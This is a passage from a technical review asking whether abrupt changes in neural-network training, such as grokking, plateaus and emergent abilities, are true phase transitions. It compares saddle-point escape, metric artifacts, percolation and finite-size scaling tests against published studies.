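### Where renormalization would be needed

None of these derivations uses RG. They reduce the problem to one or a few order parameters and minimize over them. This works because fluctuations around the minimum vanish in the limit each theory takes, either zero temperature or infinite size.

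The scalar examples show how the two kinds of transition differ. In the two-weight network, the curvature of the loss at $w = 0$ is $4(g-1)$ just above the threshold. It vanishes at $g = 1$, so the response to a small push diverges as $1/(g-1)$, with the mean-field exponent $\gamma = 1$. Ladewig and colleagues also find critical slowing down, with a small weight shrinking only as the inverse square root of time exactly at the threshold. In the three-weight network at its transition, the curvature is about 2.4 at $w = 0$ and 4.8 at $w = 0.794$. Neither minimum becomes flat, so the response to a small push stays finite at both and has no critical exponent.

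As in magnets, a first-order transition therefore gives no reason to expect universality. The size of the jump depends on details, as the table of scalar networks shows. Changing the penalty can also remove the transition. For a network with $D$ hidden layers, Ziyin and Ueda replaced the squared length of the weights in the penalty with the length raised to the power $D + 2$. The phase in which the network learns nothing then disappeared, even at very high penalties.

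In all these models, how learning begins depends on how the benefit and cost of a small order parameter grow with its size. If the benefit is linear, the network starts learning at once. If both benefit and cost are quadratic, learning can begin continuously at a threshold. If the benefit is cubic or higher-order and the cost is quadratic, learning begins with a jump. The power of the benefit is set by the number of layers in the linear networks and by the activation in the model of Nguyen and Barbier. Lev Landau's mean-field theory, which predates RG, classifies phase transitions in magnets and fluids in much the same way. RG becomes necessary when fluctuations are strong enough to change the exponents that mean-field theory predicts, as they are in the two-dimensional Ising model.

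### Minima and training paths

All these results concern the lowest minimum of a loss or the most probable region of a posterior, whereas a training run follows a path from its starting weights. An equilibrium theory can predict whether a network with given settings should eventually generalize, so it could explain why grokking occurs only in some range of weight decay or above some amount of data. As with the splitting thresholds, the length of the plateau has to be derived from the training dynamics.

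If the transition is first-order, even the final state may depend on the path taken during training. One could test this in a grokking task by training two networks at each setting of weight decay, one from random weights and one from weights that already generalize. A first-order transition should produce a range of settings in which a barrier keeps the two networks different for a very long time. If the network that started from random weights always reaches the same state as the other without crossing a barrier, the plateau was only a slow part of training.

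## Plateaus: slow escape from saddle points as the rival explanation

A plateau can occur without a barrier or a nearby phase transition. The two-weight network of the previous section has one even without a penalty on its weights. If the network learns to multiply its input by a positive number $a$, its loss, halved for convenience, is $\tfrac12(a - w_1w_2)^2$. The slope is zero at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, but the loss falls when both weights move in the same direction and rises when they move in opposite directions. Such a point is called a *saddle point*. Networks with very small random initial weights start near one.

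### One mode of a linear network

With very small training steps, each weight follows the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(a - w_1w_2), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(a - w_1w_2).$$

Near zero, the sum of the weights grows as $e^{at}$ and their difference shrinks as $e^{-at}$, so they soon become nearly equal. For equal weights, the product $s = w_1w_2$ obeys

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(a - s).$$

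Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli derived this equation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) for each *mode* of a two-layer linear network. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and $a$ measures how strongly the two go together in the data. The modes evolve independently if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and if the starting weights line up with the modes.

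The time that a mode takes to grow from $s_0$ to $s$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{2a}\,\ln\frac{s\,(a - s_0)}{s_0\,(a - s)}.$$

For $a = 1$, a strength that starts at 0.0001 reaches half its final value at time 4.6, and one that starts at 0.00000001 reaches half at time 9.2. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes 2.2 in both cases. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the two strengths reach half their final value after about 460 and 920 steps.

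If one plots each run from its start to the end of its rise, the second curve looks about twice as sharp, although the rise takes just as long. Only one variable changes, and its equation is smooth. Throughout the plateau, $s$ grows by a factor of about 7 per unit of time, but it starts too small to affect the loss.

### Longer waits in deeper networks

With three equal weights, each weight near zero grows at the rate $aw^2$. For $a = 1$, the output reaches half its final value at time 99 if the weights start at 0.01, and at time 999 if they start at 0.001. With two weights, the corresponding times are 4.6 and 6.9. The three-weight output rises in about 2.0 time units from either start, so the jump looks far more abrupt compared with the plateau before it.

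The wait is longer because the three-weight network's loss has no curvature at the origin, so the weights do not grow exponentially there. Jacot, Ged and colleagues find the same pattern in linear networks with many units (*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, 2021). As the size $\alpha$ of the starting weights shrinks, the escape time grows as $\ln(1/\alpha)$ for two layers of weights and as $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ for $L > 2$ layers. Their theorem covers the escape from the first saddle, and they conjecture that training then visits further saddles in sequence.

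Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extend the result to networks with smooth activation functions and a single output. What matters is the number $r$ of layers that start with small weights of size $\varepsilon$, not the total depth:

| Layers with small starting weights | Escape time grows as |
|---|---|
| 1 | a constant |
| 2 | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ |
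| 3 or more | $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ |

In each case the time is also inversely proportional to the length of $\mathbb{E}[yx]$, which sets the penalty threshold in the one-hidden-layer networks of Ziyin and Ueda. The theory does not apply when this length is zero, as it is for a target with no linear part. Rawal and DeWeese also find that when the network has one output, the target's features leave the first saddle together, in fixed proportions, so a target with several features does not produce several early steps.

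### From one saddle to the next

A wide network has many saddles because it contains narrower networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) starts from the best solution for a network with one hidden unit. Copying that unit and splitting its output weight between the original and the copy gives a wider network that computes the same function, and the slope of the loss is still zero. This point is usually a saddle, because making the two units differ can lower the loss.

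Training also tends to keep a wide network effectively narrow for a while. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. In many networks, a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. These are examples of *invariant manifolds*, regions of weight space that training cannot leave once it enters them. In *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, a network leaves a saddle with $h$ effective units, moves close to an invariant manifold with $h+1$, and approaches the best solution there. That solution is the next saddle, and the time spent near it is the next plateau.

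The sequence can come from the data. In a two-layer linear network, weights along a mode of strength $a$ grow as $e^{at}$. Suppose the weights start at 0.0001 and the two strongest modes have strengths 1 and 0.5. When the weights along the first mode reach about 1, those along the second are still near 0.01. All the hidden units contribute to the first mode, so the weight matrix has many non-zero entries but a rank of about one.

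Plateaus can also come from differences in the starting weights. In networks whose units respond quadratically to their own input weights, growth near zero resembles $dv/dt = v^2$. A unit that starts at $v = 0.01$ reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that started at 0.009 has only reached 0.08, so an initial lead of about 11% has grown to a factor of about twelve. One unit therefore learns while the rest stay near zero, and the weights are sparse. Linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, behaves this way, and its units are the attention heads.

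These two mechanisms imply different responses to the same change, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations:

- Adding hidden units to a linear network hardly changed the learning curve, while adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus. More heads mean smaller gaps between the largest starting values.
- Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau but the first in the linear network. In self-attention the plateaus became shorter but did not disappear.
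- Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both.

They also started linear networks from large, low-rank weights, close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell at once and later stalled on plateaus, as they had predicted. This is good evidence for the role of the manifolds, because a theory based only on small starting weights would not predict these plateaus.

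In a test closer to practice, two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units learned to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. Their loss dropped twice, each time as one more singular value of the first-layer weights grew. In the theory, the mode that ends the second plateau has a strength of 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, and 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike. As predicted, the second plateau was longer for 3 and 5, both in linear networks and in networks of rectified linear units. But the starting weights had a typical size of 0.000001. The critical initialization for rectified linear units with 784 inputs would make them about 50,000 times larger, and large random starting weights generally remove saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

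Theorists have proved the full sequence of saddles only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. Zhang and colleagues describe their account of how training moves between saddles as heuristic. The account fails for tanh networks after the first drop in loss, because rank-one weights do not keep a tanh network on an invariant manifold.

### What interchangeable units imply

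Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The same holds for attention heads and convolutional channels. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives both plateaus and power laws from this *permutation symmetry*.

Let $w_i$ hold all the weights of unit $i$, and expand the output for an input $x$ around zero weights. They assume that the output is smooth and that a unit whose weights are zero has zero slope, whatever the other units do. A linear term would violate this condition, and so would a term that multiplies the weights of two different units. The leading term is therefore a separate quadratic expression for each unit, with the same matrix for all of them because they are interchangeable:

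$$f(x) - f_0(x) \approx \sum_i w_i^{\top} A(x)\, w_i.$$

Here $f_0$ is the output at zero weights, and the architecture enters only through $A(x)$. For attention with trainable value and output weights, the query and key weights, which set how much a head attends to each position, do not appear at this order. Each head begins by averaging over all positions equally.

The output depends on the units only through the matrix $M = \sum_i w_iw_i^{\top}$, whose size does not grow with the number of units. If the data's features do not compete, each eigenvalue $z$ of $M$ follows

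$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z\,(r - Cz),$$

which is the one-mode equation again, with $r = 2a$ and $C = 2$. A feature that starts at size $\varepsilon$ switches on at about $\frac1r\ln\frac1\varepsilon$.

Many such steps can add up to a smooth curve, like the jumps in the theory of Nguyen and Barbier. Suppose the rates fall off as $r_k \propto k^{-p}$ and the features' contributions to the loss as $k^{-q}$, with $q$ above 1. After time $t$, measured in units of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the network has learned the features up to about $k = t^{1/p}$. The rest contribute

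$$\sum_{k > t^{1/p}} k^{-q} \;\propto\; t^{-(q-1)/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ and $q = 1.5$, a hundred times as much training cuts the remaining loss to a tenth. Ben Arous and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Quadratic Neural Networks in High Dimensions*, had already derived power laws in training time for two-layer quadratic networks. As in the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, the exponent comes from the data.

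Ziyin and colleagues compared the approximation with trained networks of four kinds, including a convolutional network and multi-head attention, under three training methods. The approximation matched the networks almost exactly when the starting weights were of size 0.01, but visibly diverged from them at 0.2. The power law appeared in a network whose input features and target were constructed to have the required spectra, but not in an ordinary tanh network trained on the raw input. The theorem excludes rectified linear units and normalization layers. Some plateaus in the experiments do not fit the quadratic theory, and Ziyin and colleagues attribute these to cubic and higher terms.

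One of their theorems resembles coarse-graining. If the data span $k$ directions in the space of a unit's weights, a network with $k + 1$ units can reproduce the outputs of any wider one on the training data at every training step. The narrower network has the same form, with $A$ reduced and the learning rate increased by the same factor. But this change only rescales $M$, so repeating it makes nothing grow or shrink. Unlike an RG step, it has no relevant directions that could explain why different architectures behave alike. Here they behave alike because they share the first term of an expansion.

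### Saddle delay and critical slowing down

Adding the penalty from the previous section puts both kinds of slowness into one equation. With half the penalty, to match the halved loss, the strength obeys

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\,(a - g - s).$$

The threshold is at $g = a$. Below it, the strength reaches half of its final value $a - g$ after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2(a-g)}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{a-g}{s_0} - 1\Big).$$

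The factor in front is the relaxation time, which diverges at the threshold and causes critical slowing down. The logarithm is the saddle delay, which depends on how close to zero the network starts. For $a = 1$:

| Starting strength | Penalty $g$ | Time to half height | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 35 | 22 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 230 | 220 |

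Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau without changing how long the rise takes. Moving the penalty towards the threshold lengthens both, so the rise no longer looks sudden. An experimenter can therefore separate the two effects by varying the starting weights and the penalty independently and measuring how long the plateau and the rise each last.

Critical slowing down also occurs on the other side of the threshold. If $g$ exceeds $a$, the strength decays to zero at the rate $2(g - a)$. There is no saddle to escape there, so a slowdown on both sides would suggest a critical point. The exponent of the slowdown would also be informative, because it differs between systems. Here the relaxation time grows as the inverse of the distance to the threshold, as in mean-field theory, while in the two-dimensional Ising model with single-spin updates it grows as the inverse of that distance raised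 to a power of about 2.2.

A logarithmic delay is a less reliable sign of a saddle, because with three or more layers and small starting weights the delay follows a power law instead. That power law is in the size of the starting weights, however, not the distance from a threshold. Curvature is also less reliable in deeper networks. Near the saddle of a two-layer network, the loss has clearly negative curvature in one direction, whereas at a critical point this curvature is zero, but near the saddle of a deeper network it is almost zero too.

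A learning curve can also appear to sharpen with network size simply because larger networks started closer to the saddle. Jacot and colleagues trained linear networks with four layers of weights and hidden widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, and set the variance of the initial weights to a power of the width. When the variance fell faster than one over the width, wider networks had longer plateaus. When it fell exactly as one over the width, the plateaus were equally long at widths 100 and 1,000. When it fell more slowly, the wide networks had no plateaus.

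Both accounts involve symmetry breaking. In the two-weight network, changing the sign of both weights leaves the output unchanged, so the final weights can be both positive or both negative, depending on the random start. Whether a magnet ends up magnetized up or down is settled in the same way. When a Curie-Weiss magnet is suddenly cooled from a high temperature to half its critical temperature, zero magnetization becomes unstable, and the initial imbalance between up and down spins grows as $e^t$, where $t$ is the number of attempted flips per spin. Among $N$ spins this imbalance starts at about $1/\sqrt N$, so ordering takes about 4.6 attempted flips per spin in a magnet with 10,000 spins and about 9.2 in one with 100 million.

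Training from small weights resembles this sudden cooling more than it resembles a magnet held at its critical temperature. The network and the cooled magnet both start in an unstable symmetric state, and the plateau lasts until a small asymmetry has grown. Ziyin and colleagues propose that $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the starting strength, acts as the system size, because the steps become sharp as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. In the cooled magnet, however, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ corresponds to the logarithm of the number of spins, so the steps sharpen slowly. Making the rise ten times shorter relative to the plateau would mean reducing $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-40}$.

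### The plateau in grokking

Slow escape from the saddle at zero explains a plateau in the training loss. A grokking network has already left that saddle by the time it fits its training examples, long before it generalizes. A saddle could still cause the delay if the memorizing solution is itself unstable and the general solution starts small and grows, as the five frequencies did in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Yang's pitchfork account has this form, but it needs an additional force to make the delay long enough.

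*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) offers another explanation, based on the size of the weights. It finds that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and depends on the ratio between the weight norms (the overall lengths of the weight vector) of the memorizing and generalizing solutions. If weight decay acts alone, the norm shrinks exponentially and the delay grows with the logarithm of this ratio. Saddle delay has the same logarithmic form, except that it comes from a small quantity growing rather than a large one shrinking. But weight decay alone cannot account for all of the delay in Yang's runs, which lasted at least nine decay periods, long enough for it to reduce the weights by a factor of about 8,000.

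*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that holding the weight norm above the value at which grokking usually occurs delayed generalization but did not prevent it, which counts against treating that value as a phase boundary. Varying the norm changed the grokking time by a factor of about 19, while varying the learning rate changed it by a factor of about 2. The delay followed a law of the same form in an attention model and a fully connected network, but the exponent was about twice as large in the attention model, so the exponent is not universal.

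A third possible cause of the delay is a real barrier. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay to networks trapped in a local minimum of the kind a first-order transition produces. Random variation between training batches eventually pushes them out, and the logarithm of the escape time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If escape takes 150 steps at one batch size, doubling the batch size would raise this to about 22,000, ignoring smaller factors. A saddle has no such barrier, so batch size should matter much less, and halving the learning rate should roughly double the number of steps. The twofold effect of the learning rate in the intervention study fits a saddle or slow shrinking more easily than a barrier, but the strength of this evidence depends on the range of learning rates tested.

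Testing for critical slowing down in grokking requires measuring delays close to a boundary. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* maps the mean grokking time for addition modulo 113 against the fraction of sums used for training and the weight decay, and finds grokking in a band of intermediate settings. If the edge of that band is a continuous transition, the grokking time should diverge as a power of the distance to the edge, and the rise in test accuracy should take proportionally longer. If the delay grows near the edge but the rise stays equally fast, slow escape is the better explanation.

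## Telling a phase transition from a fast smooth change

The choice of score or axis can make a network's smooth improvement look like a sudden jump in the learning curve.

Suppose a language model has to write an answer of 50 *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and gets credit only if all 50 are correct. If each token independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole answer is correct is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token, it rises to about 60%. A small test set can hide the early progress, because a model with a true score of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of getting none of 100 questions right.

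Logarithmic time axes have a similar effect. In Nanda and colleagues' addition run, the test loss fell between about epoch 9,400 and epoch 14,000. If the plot ends at epoch 14,000, this fall takes up a third of the width on a linear axis and 4% on a logarithmic axis that starts at epoch 1.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the score. They assumed for illustration that a model's loss per token falls as a power of its number of parameters $N$, say $(c/N)^a$. The probability of getting a token right is then $e^{-(c/N)^a}$,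 and for an answer of $n$ tokens

$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-n\,(c/N)^a}.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of score can make smooth improvement look abrupt, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. For long answers, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by the number of wrong digits. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores: exact match, and one that gives full marks if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and zero otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing scores with sharp thresholds.

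Under their formula, going from 10% to 90% accuracy requires $N$ to grow by a factor of $22^{1/a}$, whatever the length of the answer. On a logarithmic axis of model size, longer answers therefore shift the curve towards larger models without making it steeper. The jump looks more sudden for longer answers in published plots because the flat start of the curve moves into the range of models tested. If one treats answer length as system size, the jump is a crossover, since it doesn't sharpen as answers get longer.

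### What a smoother score does not remove

A continuous score can also mislead. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give the example of a score that averages the errors in each digit. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 get the same score, although 22 is much closer. Such a score can rise even if the model gets no better at addition.

Some tasks have a real threshold in model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage explanation. The result does show that small models lack some abilities under any reasonable score. But a minimum number of layers is a limit on what a network can compute. For a phase transition, the change would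 also have to sharpen as some other size variable grows.

Repeating the same training run many times gives more general evidence. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts on addition examples with up to 35 digits, then tested them on examples with 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The groups remained distinct when the team replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

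As models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Training one model at each size may therefore show a sharp jump or a smooth trend, depending on the random starts. The two groups of runs appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Zhao and colleagues found similar groups among 80 retrained copies of a language model with half a billion parameters. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the new training data, some copies learned the answer format and others did not.

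*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps, while others persist, with runs falling into two groups. Two groups at the same setting resemble the coexisting phases of a first-order transition. At such a transition, however, the range of settings in which both outcomes are common should shrink as the system grows. Zhao and colleagues mostly varied model size itself, so their results do not show whether the range shrinks.

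Jumps within a single training run can also still appear when the score is changed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. For one task, continuing a repeated sequence, it tracked the probability of the single correct next token, a score that involves neither a long answer nor a threshold. This probability stayed very small and then jumped between two saved checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied between runs, and it came earlier on average in larger models. Some small models never learned the task.

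The jump coincided with a change in attention. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the new ability. They also trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each depending on three of 16 input bits. Each drop in the loss came when the network learned which inputs mattered for one output. When they built the right pattern into the attention from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the task almost at once.

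These jumps are real changes inside the network, so the metric argument does not explain them, but they do not require a phase transition either. Slow escape from a saddle point produces a random delay followed by a fast rise, and adding attention heads made learning more efficient here, as it did in the linear self-attention studied by Zhang and colleagues.

### A percolation threshold

Lubana and colleagues proposed a mechanism with a true phase transition. They trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, all divided into ten classes. A sentence is valid only if it pairs an entity with a property from the same class. The training sentences contain only some of the valid pairs, so the network has to infer the others. For example, if a man and a lawyer share one property, another property of the man probably applies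 to the lawyer too.

One can draw each entity and each property as a point and each observed pair as a line between them. The network can infer a new pair only if a chain of lines connects its two members. *Percolation theory* describes when such chains become long. Suppose that each possible pair appears with probability $p$, and let $E$ and $K$ be the numbers of entities and properties. An entity then connects to about $pK$ properties, each of which connects to about $pE$ entities. Every two steps along the chains multiply the number of entities reached by $p^2EK$. If this is below 1, the chains die out and all the clusters are small. If it is above 1, one cluster contains a finite share of all the points. The threshold is therefore

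$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}},$$

which corresponds to about $\sqrt{EK}$ observed pairs, or 4,000 in this language. Just above it, the largest cluster grows in proportion to $p - p_c$. The transition is continuous, with a critical exponent $\beta = 1$, and it sharpens as the number of points grows.

A model sees more pairs of entities and properties as it trains, so Lubana and colleagues predicted that it would start matching entities with new properties after a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of properties. When they varied $K$ and divided the training time by $\sqrt K$, the onsets lined up. In a second task, unscrambling sentences, the onset was instead proportional to $K^{1.5}$, for which they have no explanation. Doubling the number of entities raised this exponent to almost 2 but left the exponent for matching at 0.5.

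The agreement for matching is impressive because the prediction came from the structure of the data, without a fit to the learning curves. But the formula predicts only how the onset moves, not its absolute position. The network reached the onset after roughly 10,000 batches of sentences, so it presumably needs many examples of each pair. Lubana and colleagues did not measure whether the rise sharpens as the language grows or whether its early part has $\beta = 1$, which would distinguish percolation from another mechanism with the same square root.

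### How finite-size scaling works

To test for sharpening, physicists measure the same transition at several sizes. Take a magnet with side length $L$. Close to its critical point, the only other length that matters is the correlation length $\xi$, so the magnet's behaviour depends on the ratio $L/\xi$. Since $\xi \sim |T - T_c|^{-\nu}$, the magnetization has the form

$$m = L^{-\beta/\nu}\, F\big((T - T_c)\,L^{1/\nu}\big),$$

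with the same function $F$ for every size. If one multiplies $m$ by $L^{\beta/\nu}$ and plots it against $(T-T_c)L^{1/\nu}$, the curves for all sizes should fall on top of one another. This is a *data collapse*. By the same argument, the peak of the susceptibility grows as $L^{\gamma/\nu}$. In the planar Ising model, doubling the side halves the width of the transition and makes the peak 3.4 times as high.

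The *Binder cumulant* finds the critical point without knowledge of any exponent. It measures the shape of the distribution of $m$ over many samples:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets are averages. In a hot magnet, $m$ has a bell-shaped distribution around zero, for which $\langle m^4\rangle = 3\langle m^2\rangle^2$, so $U = 0$. In a cold one, $m$ is close to either $+m_0$ or $-m_0$, and $U = 2/3$. At the critical point, the distribution gets narrower as the magnet grows, but its shape stays the same. In the Curie-Weiss model, for example, it is proportional to $e^{-Nm^4/12}$ there, which gives $U = 0.27$ for every large $N$. The curves of $U$ against temperature for different sizes therefore cross at the critical point.

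At a first-order transition, $U$ can become negative. If $m$ is zero in one phase and $m_0$ in the other, and a fraction $q$ of the samples are in the second phase, then $U = 1 - 1/(3q)$. With $q = 0.1$, this is about −2.3.

| As the system grows | Crossover | Continuous transition | First-order transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the change | Stops shrinking | Shrinks as $L^{-1/\nu}$ | Shrinks as one over the volume |
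| Susceptibility peak | Levels off | Grows as $L^{\gamma/\nu}$ | Grows as the volume |
| Binder curves | No lasting common crossing | Cross at the critical point | Can develop a deep negative minimum |
| Distribution of $m$ near the threshold | One narrowing peak | Keeps its shape | Two separate peaks |

The method works in learning models whose threshold is known from theory. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), Binder curves for matrices of different sizes cross at a critical training step size, and the order parameter approaches its predicted value as the matrices grow. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) applies the same test to a network that stores patterns and fails to recall them above a certain load. The failure becomes steeper in larger networks, and the Binder curves cross near the critical load.

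No single sign is enough to establish a phase transition. *Frustration without Glass* (2026) combines three signs to argue against a crossover in a disordered network model: a stable crossing point of the Binder curves, a susceptibility peak that grows and narrows, and a common scaling variable. However, the sizes it uses for this argument range only from 20 to 26 nodes. A data collapse is particularly easy to achieve, because one can adjust the threshold and the exponents until the curves agree. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026), which treats the number of training examples as the size, fits collapses using both an exponential law and a power law for the correlation length. The power-law fits give $\nu$ of about 8 and 11 for two of its settings. With $\nu = 8$, ten times as much data narrows the transition by only a quarter, so a moderate range of sizes could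 hardly distinguish this from no sharpening.

Small systems also deviate from the scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a law for how models' abilities change with scale, and includes a correction for this deviation proportional to $L^{-\omega}$. Estimating $\omega$ as well as the other exponents requires a wide range of sizes.

### The test on modular addition

Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this programme to grokking in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained small transformers on addition modulo a prime $p$. The system size was $p$, and the control parameter was the fraction $f$ of all $p^2$ sums used for training. The first set of runs covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. The second covered 6 primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. They trained from 50 random starts at each setting, for about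 9,800 runs in total.

The order parameter measures how the network's internal vectors vary when it is given unseen sums. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the variance along the five directions with the most variance and the variance along all the others, averaged over the last 40 measurements of each run. It is large when a few directions dominate, as expected after the network has found a compact rule. The test therefore checks whether a boundary in $f$ separates two kinds of final state, as a physicist would check for a magnet in equilibrium, and not whether the jump in time is sharp.

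The order parameter changed more steeply as $p$ grew. The Binder curves crossed near $f = 0.39$ in the first set and $f = 0.418$ in the second, without a significant drift as $p$ increased. The spread of the crossings among pairs of primes fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

Bi and colleagues then fitted two formulas to the peak of the susceptibility, which they defined through the variance of the order parameter across random starts. One was a power law in $p$, as at a phase transition, and the other was proportional to $1 - e^{-bp}$, which levels off as at a crossover. They compared the fits using the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The power law did better by 11.4 in the first set and 16.8 in the second, where a difference of 10 counts as strong evidence. Both formulas have two parameters, so these differences reflect only how closely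 each fits the data. If each prime contributes one peak, the squared errors of the saturating formula were about 2.4 times as large as those of the power law in the first set and 16 times as large in the second.

This is good evidence against that particular formula, and Bi and colleagues describe it that way. The formula bends downwards from the start, so it cannot fit a peak that grows faster than $p$. But a peak that came from a crossover, growing quickly up to $p = 400$ and levelling off at 1,000, would also count against the formula.

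The Binder crossing is weaker evidence than it would be in a magnet. Up and down are equivalent for a magnet, so its magnetization has a natural zero. The order parameter used here is zero when the top five directions hold exactly half of the variance, which has no special meaning for the task. For a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the definition of $U$ gives

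$$U = \frac23\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}\right)^2.$$

Two curves then cross wherever two primes have the same ratio of mean to spread. A critical point can produce a common crossing without the magnet's symmetry, as Bi and colleagues correctly say, but curves can also cross when there is no critical point. Some pairs of primes had several crossings, and Bi and colleagues kept those on the main branch. The choice of five directions also matters somewhat. Three directions gave consistent results, but ten weakened the separation. Ten would be a natural choice if the network used five frequencies, like the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed, because each frequency needs two directions.

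#### First-order or continuous?

The evidence on the order of the transition conflicts. In the first set, the minimum of $U$, extrapolated to infinite $p$, was $0.001 \pm 0.157$, which somewhat favours a continuous transition. In the second, the minimum was negative for the two largest primes, and the extrapolation gave $-0.67 \pm 0.11$. A negative minimum would fit the first-order theory of Rubin and colleagues, but a first-order transition should also split the final states into two groups near the boundary, and Bi and colleagues found only one group at every setting they examined. A few extreme runs could also make $U$ negative. Bi and colleagues leave the order unresolved.

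The exponents are even less certain. Estimates of $1/\nu$ ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared, so doubling $p$ might narrow the transition by a factor of 1.4 or by a factor of 8. Their data collapse fitted almost too well, which they take as a sign of overfitting or too small a range of sizes (the largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest). *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* also treats $p$ as the size. It reports a collapse of 350 runs with $\nu$ of 1.50 or 1.39, depending on the quantity, while its coarse-graining map gives 1.444.

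Subtraction and multiplication also produced crossings and growing peaks, at fractions of about 0.465 and 0.431 respectively. Universality allows different thresholds, but without stable exponents we can't test whether it holds across the operations.

#### What changes along with $p$

Enlarging a magnet adds more of the same material, whereas increasing $p$ changes the number of possible answers and the number of examples while the network stays the same. Bi and colleagues chose $p$ because it keeps the type of task and the architecture fixed, and they warn that capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger $p$. This may already happen within their range, because the network represents each number with 128 values and so can give every number its own independent direction only up to $p = 128$. All six primes in the second set are above 128.

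The amount of training per example changes as well. Every run lasted at most 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step. At $f = 0.4$, this allows about 18,000 passes through the training data for $p = 53$ but only 325 for $p = 397$. Grokking can take very long near the edge of the region where it occurs, so the measured boundary might partly separate networks that generalize within 40,000 steps from those that need longer. Repeating the runs near the boundary with a higher step limit would show whether the boundary moves.

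Increasing the network's width along with $p$, much as Rubin and colleagues enlarge the network and task together in their theory, would be closer to adding more material to a magnet. The boundary sharpens between $p = 53$ and $p = 397$, which favours a transition over the simplest kind of crossover, but the results do not show that the sharpening would continue.

### Avalanches in the gradient

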